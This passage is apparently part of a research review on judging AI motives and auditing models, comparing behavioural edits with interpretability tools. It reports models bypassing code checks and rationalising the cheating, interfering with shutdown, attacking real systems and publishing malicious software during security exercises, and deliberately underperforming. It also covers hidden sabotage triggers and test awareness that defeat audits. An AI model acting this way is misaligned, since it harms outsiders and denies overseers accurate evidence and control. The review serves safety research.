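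How often a model gives a reason is a poor guide to how much that reason matters. A model could mention the law in every run and, if its other reasons were sufficient, still disclose just as often without it.

Kimi K2 Thinking's answers about cheating depended on whose behaviour it was judging. It called its own solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases when asked immediately after a run, but never called the same kind of run legitimate when it was described from outside. The model could evidently recognise the cheating, so it may have been rationalising when it defended its own solutions.

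*Model Incrimination*, a related 2026 paper, examines the same model's shortcuts in a coding task. The model had to submit a small change, but a check blocked the change because of existing errors in the code. Sometimes the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort.

It was harder to find out whether the model knew that the user would object. The researchers let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. A model hiding a shortcut should prefer a narrow review, but Kimi K2 Thinking didn't choose one more often after taking shortcuts. That could mean it had nothing to hide, misunderstood the choice, or suspected a test, so the paper leaves open whether it knew the user would object.

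### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Aditya and Gerson distinguish this from noticing that a situation seems artificial. A model can't easily adjust its behaviour to look good if it hasn't identified what the test measures.

In the funding-email experiments, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of its runs, and it disclosed about as often in those runs as in the others. This suggests that suspecting a test had little effect on disclosure, but the model could have suspected one without writing it down. The runs in which it mentioned a test may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Varying how realistic the scenario is would be a more direct check.

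Suspicion can make a model behave worse as well as better. The Google DeepMind team found that in 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Among failures where Gemini had been told in advance to allow shutdown, the figure was 89%. Gemini may have interfered partly because it thought getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

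### Standards of evidence for motives

Shutdown resistance is one of the main examples in *Position*, where Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often use words such as "deception" and "self-preservation" when they have shown only how a model behaves. They propose a stricter standard that matches each claim to one of three levels of evidence.

| Level | What the evidence has to show |
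|---|---|
| Behavioural | How often a model does something under stated conditions |
| Functional | That the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic use |
| Causal | What brings the behaviour about, using interventions and tests of other explanations |

Kimi K2.5's disclosure rate of 65% is behavioural evidence. The edits provide causal evidence that the files' ethical content influenced that rate, but they don't identify anything inside the model that corresponds to ethical concern. Gupta and colleagues would require a separate intervention on the network to support the claim that the model contains such a thing.

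They also warn about using language models to grade behaviour, as most of these case studies do. When they graded the same answers with different judges and scoring rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparing two versions of a scenario with the same judge reduces this problem, though the edit itself may still affect the judge's grades.

Waiting for better evidence could be dangerous. Companies and governments used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, and that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use. A company can therefore act on a harmful behaviour before it knows the motive, as long as it doesn't present a guess about the motive as fact.

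### From experiments to real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic had to revise a guess about why its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Because the models often called their surroundings a simulation, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) suggested that they had attacked real targets by mistake.

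In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its new assessment added a fourth incident but concentrated on the original three. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

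Anthropic then edited the record of the run and let the model continue. If the model was attacking because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have made it less likely to attack. Stronger evidence, placed just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. An unmistakable statement that the system was real stopped the original plan, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. The model apparently accepted a substantial risk of causing harm, though it avoided harm that was certain.

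The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was a real company. It acted against the target in about 69% of unedited continuations, and extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition reduced it to zero. The model seems to have treated its access as permitted without checking.

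A third model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Investigators who saw only the original run would have greatly overestimated how reliably the model would stop.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. This explanation involves more than simple confusion and resembles the task-completion explanation of shutdown resistance, except that the harm affected outsiders.

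The edited replays could not reproduce the incidents exactly because another model simulated the responses of outside systems. Each replay also began after the original model had chosen a course, and that history affected the results. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, and has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the records for a separate investigation.

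To compare newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise from scratch. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

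## Behavioural experiments compared with interpretability tools

Researchers needed a long series of edits to work out why Kimi K2.5 disclosed a company's surveillance work in a funding email. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment and used the results to test tools that read a model's activations. If a tool reveals why a model did something, an investigator with the tool should better predict which edits will change the behaviour.

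### How CHIVE works

Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

1. A target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
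3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and another model uses the yes-or-no question to count how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function that picks a random whole number. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, "max", rounds down and adds its second, "min", so the inputs 10 and 2 give a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, saying for example that it ran from 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. The script's author had accidentally created a cue conflict, because the names implied a different range from the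 arithmetic, and Gemma followed the names.

Rates based on 30 answers are imprecise. If a model shows a behaviour half the time, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if it moved by 15 points or less. They discarded results in between.

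### The prediction test

The researchers gave another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. This predictor had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. About half the claims were false, but even these were plausible, because the investigator had thought each edit worth testing.

Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Others were a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it down into features with short labels.

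The table shows how often each predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more probable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

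With Gemma as the target model, none of the tools helped, and two made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse. The tools did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

The predictor without tools ran no experiments, so this compares interpretability tools with careful reading. Behavioural experiments supplied the correct answers, and it would be circular to count that as evidence that they work better than the tools.

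### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output usually described both the feature in the claim and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims for which the predictor had used the natural-language autoencoder. Only 3 of these claims (0.6%) had autoencoder descriptions that explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour. Searching the whole transcript, instead of only the parts the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

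Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. They contained some information, but almost all of it was already in the transcript. Adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by 0.001.

The tools did sometimes give the predictor good reason to change its prediction. Gemma had described an odd expression in some decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a compiled program) as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The predictor at first attributed this mistake to the surrounding code. But the autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention decompilers, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake if shown the expression alone.

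In another case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named the streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Overall, the autoencoder made Opus more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, and its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the tool did not make Opus better at telling which edits mattered.

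### How far the result reaches

All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, and three work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models. They had little obvious reason to want a negative result. They give several reasons not to generalize too far from it.

Anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it, without an interpretability tool. Researchers mainly want these tools for questions they can't check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's behaviour. The behaviours in CHIVE were also mostly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model writing code to fool a grader might have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing.

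Safety reports also often include claims about what a model believed, such as that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. A tool might detect such a belief even if it can't predict the effect of an edit. But the claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without the belief, and that is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues think causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence for now. They also recommend that safety reports distinguish what the tools revealed from what a reader could have seen in the transcript.

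Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment. Their result is therefore not evidence against methods that change activations, such as the ones used to trace addition in several models.

### Can a model learn to predict itself?

The experiments also provided training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a given edit would change its behaviour, then tested it on a new task. Users had asked the model to judge someone's conduct and included their own opinion, and the model had to predict whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. Before training, it answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't.

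When the researchers trained a different model on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. This suggests that Qwen3-8B had learned how it tends to behave, rather than how to observe its own workings.

### Finding an objective that researchers planted

Interpretability tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or habit and investigators try to find it. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, the hidden objective was to please the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. Teams used several techniques, including looking at which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. The same study also used methods that need no access to activations, such as having the model write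 the user's side of a conversation, so the success can't be credited to internal access alone.

In another 2025 game, investigators tried to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify them. Other audits have done well with conversations alone. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations with each model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This test was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

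AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and succeeded if any of them was right.

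With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, none of which needed access to activations, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They generated many varied prompts that made the model continue a raw text, write the user's messages, or complete an answer someone else had begun. Tools that used the model's internals helped with the easiest models, raising success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, these tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate on average.

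Both kinds of tool helped the agent find planted behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped to find this. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it.

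The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not always reach the right answer when it had good evidence. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same tool, so the success rates partly reflect the agent's skill.

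### Why a planted objective may be easier to read

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this training leaves traces in the model's activations even on text unrelated to the behaviour. They gave 33 such models and their originals the same random web text and compared the activations on the first five tokens. In a model trained to love cats, the difference corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty". Adding this difference to the model's activations turned a joke about a barista into one about cats.

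An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise found that the changes from this kind of training were concentrated in a small part of the difference between the two models' weights.

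A planted preference for cats therefore stands out, because nothing in the text is about cats. In CHIVE's behaviours, by contrast, the cause was something already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min". A tool that reports "max" and "min" has told the investigator nothing new. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tool did well in auditing games and poorly in their test.

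How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how often interpretability tools identify it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation was about the military. They adjusted the training so that all models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in models the researchers had trained directly on examples of it. The average was 10.8% when the researchers worked the examples into a stage of the model's original training, and 16.3% when they trained a new model on the answers of one that already had the habit.

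Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect, even with equal amounts of related and unrelated data. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large ones. But an objective a model picked up by accident during ordinary training would probably be more like the habits that were harder to read. The best results also generally depended on comparing a model with its original, and there may be no suitable original for a goal that developed gradually.

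Narrow training may help behavioural methods too. In AuditBench, making a model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents, possibly because it prompts them to reproduce similar documents. The best prompting tools could therefore also be less successful at finding accidental goals than their success rates suggest.

### One agent, tested from outside and inside

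In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both behavioural experiments and interpretability tools to study the same agent. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time towards a goal in grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text.

The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. An agent that had only learned to go right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed this test.

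However, a useless key could distract the agent. It picked up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door to unlock, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those grids were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The reinforcement-learning agent that collected too many keys had learned this from rewards in its own maze.

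To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct it from the agent's activations just before it started to reason. The best type of probe labelled roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their real positions on average, but missed many of the walls.

They then worked out the best moves on this reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the agent's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal, which behaviour alone could not have shown.

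The evidence for this is limited, because the real grid accounted for about 87% of the agent's moves, more than the reconstructed one did. The probe also makes errors, and a wrong map will sometimes make a bad move look sensible by coincidence. Using a map reconstructed from a different grid would show how often this happens. In the grids with the most walls, where the agent made the most mistakes, the reconstructed map accounted for only 37.4% of those mistakes.

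The behavioural and probe results therefore broadly agreed, but interventions did not confirm that the agent used the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced the agent's activations with activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no effect. In the cheese maze, by contrast, changing one activation had often redirected the agent.

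### The best case for each approach

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that researchers should study AI agents by observing them systematically and changing their surroundings. They point out that agents with equal scores can behave differently. In one of their examples, a robot controller that only ever switches motors fully on or off matched the scores of conventional controllers in simulation, but could damage the hardware on a real robot.

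The main strength of behavioural experiments is their generality. An experimenter can give the same test to a rat, a person and a language model, and a new architecture doesn't make the test obsolete. CHIVE ran it on five models. Behavioural tests also measure what the system will do, which is what people ultimately care about. Cherep and colleagues regard interpretability as complementary, and warn that failing to detect a capacity doesn't show it is absent.

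Behavioural experiments can miss a strategy that no test triggers. Suppose a model would sabotage its developer only after seeing a particular password. Testers who don't know the password could run millions of conversations without seeing any sabotage. A model might also behave well because it expects bad behaviour to lead to retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to such deception. Studying the network itself could in principle reveal a harmful goal before anything triggers it.

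The planted behaviours offer some support for this hope. Signs of a love of cats appeared in random web text, and features about AI policy appeared in answers to general questions, both without the situation that triggers the behaviour. But narrow training may exaggerate these traces. Tools that read activations can also find only what is active at the time. If the model doesn't represent the sabotage until the password appears, investigators would have to find the mechanism in its weights, which is much harder.

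### What counts as having a goal

Both approaches assume that the model has a definite goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute this with the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry, and each answer raises further questions, such as whether cream cheese would count. Defining a goal as whatever the behaviour is best for is also a problem, because if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, and wandering at random counts as the best possible search.

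Looking inside the mouse would not settle what its goal is. Different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe trained on one may fail on another. A mouse's goal may also depend partly on its environment. A mouse that represents only "something yellow" may still be looking for cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing it has come across.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to try to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature inside a network, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. Raw weights are hard to read even when they contain the information, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge, and researchers in the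 other studies looked at activations instead.

The conceptual problem is more serious, but it may not matter much in practice. Whether the mouse wants any cheese or only cheddar can stay an open question until someone needs the answer, and then they can offer it brie. Developers can find out whether an agent will disable its monitoring software without completely defining its goal, but they need to remember that "wants cheese" summarizes the tests so far and may be wrong about the next one. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching agents in realistic simulations and accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful.

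### Choosing between the methods

Reading activations and changing them are both internal methods, but they provide very different evidence, so the table separates them.

| | Editing the situation | Reading activations | Changing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to run the model many times | The model's activations, and usually a tool trained for that model | The activations, and the ability to alter them during a run |
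| Main cost | Collecting and grading answers | Training the tool and filtering its output | Finding which activations to change |
| Causal strength | Can show that part of the situation affects behaviour | Correlation only | Can show that an internal state affects behaviour |
| New hypotheses | Come from unexpected answers | Come from unexpected concepts | Mostly tests existing ones |
| If the model recognises a test | It may behave well in every version | The recognition may be visible | Removing the recognition may change the behaviour |

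CHIVE's investigations cost about $1.90 each with 30 answers per edit, and about $0.90 with fewer edits and 10 answers per edit. These figures exclude the cost of running the target model. Internal tools can be just as cheap to use once someone has built them, but a sparse autoencoder for Gemma doesn't work on Qwen. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter their tools' output in several stages because it was too long and noisy for an agent to use.

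Supporters of interpretability tools often say that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the tool indicated that it had chosen the rhyme before starting the line. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at its cause. The right explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every case, and usually in all 10.

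This is a small test, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. It also began with behaviour that someone had already noticed. An internal tool may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. CHIVE can also find behaviour that nobody suspected, but only if it appears in at least 30% of the answers to some prompt, so it would miss a model that sabotaged one task in a hundred.

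Evaluation awareness is the biggest problem for behavioural experiments. If a model recognises both the original and the edited prompt as tests, it may behave well in both, and the experimenter will see no difference. A probe might detect this recognition even if the model never mentions it. To find out whether the recognition changed the model's behaviour, researchers would have to suppress the recognition and see whether the model behaves worse, while checking that they had not simply damaged the model.
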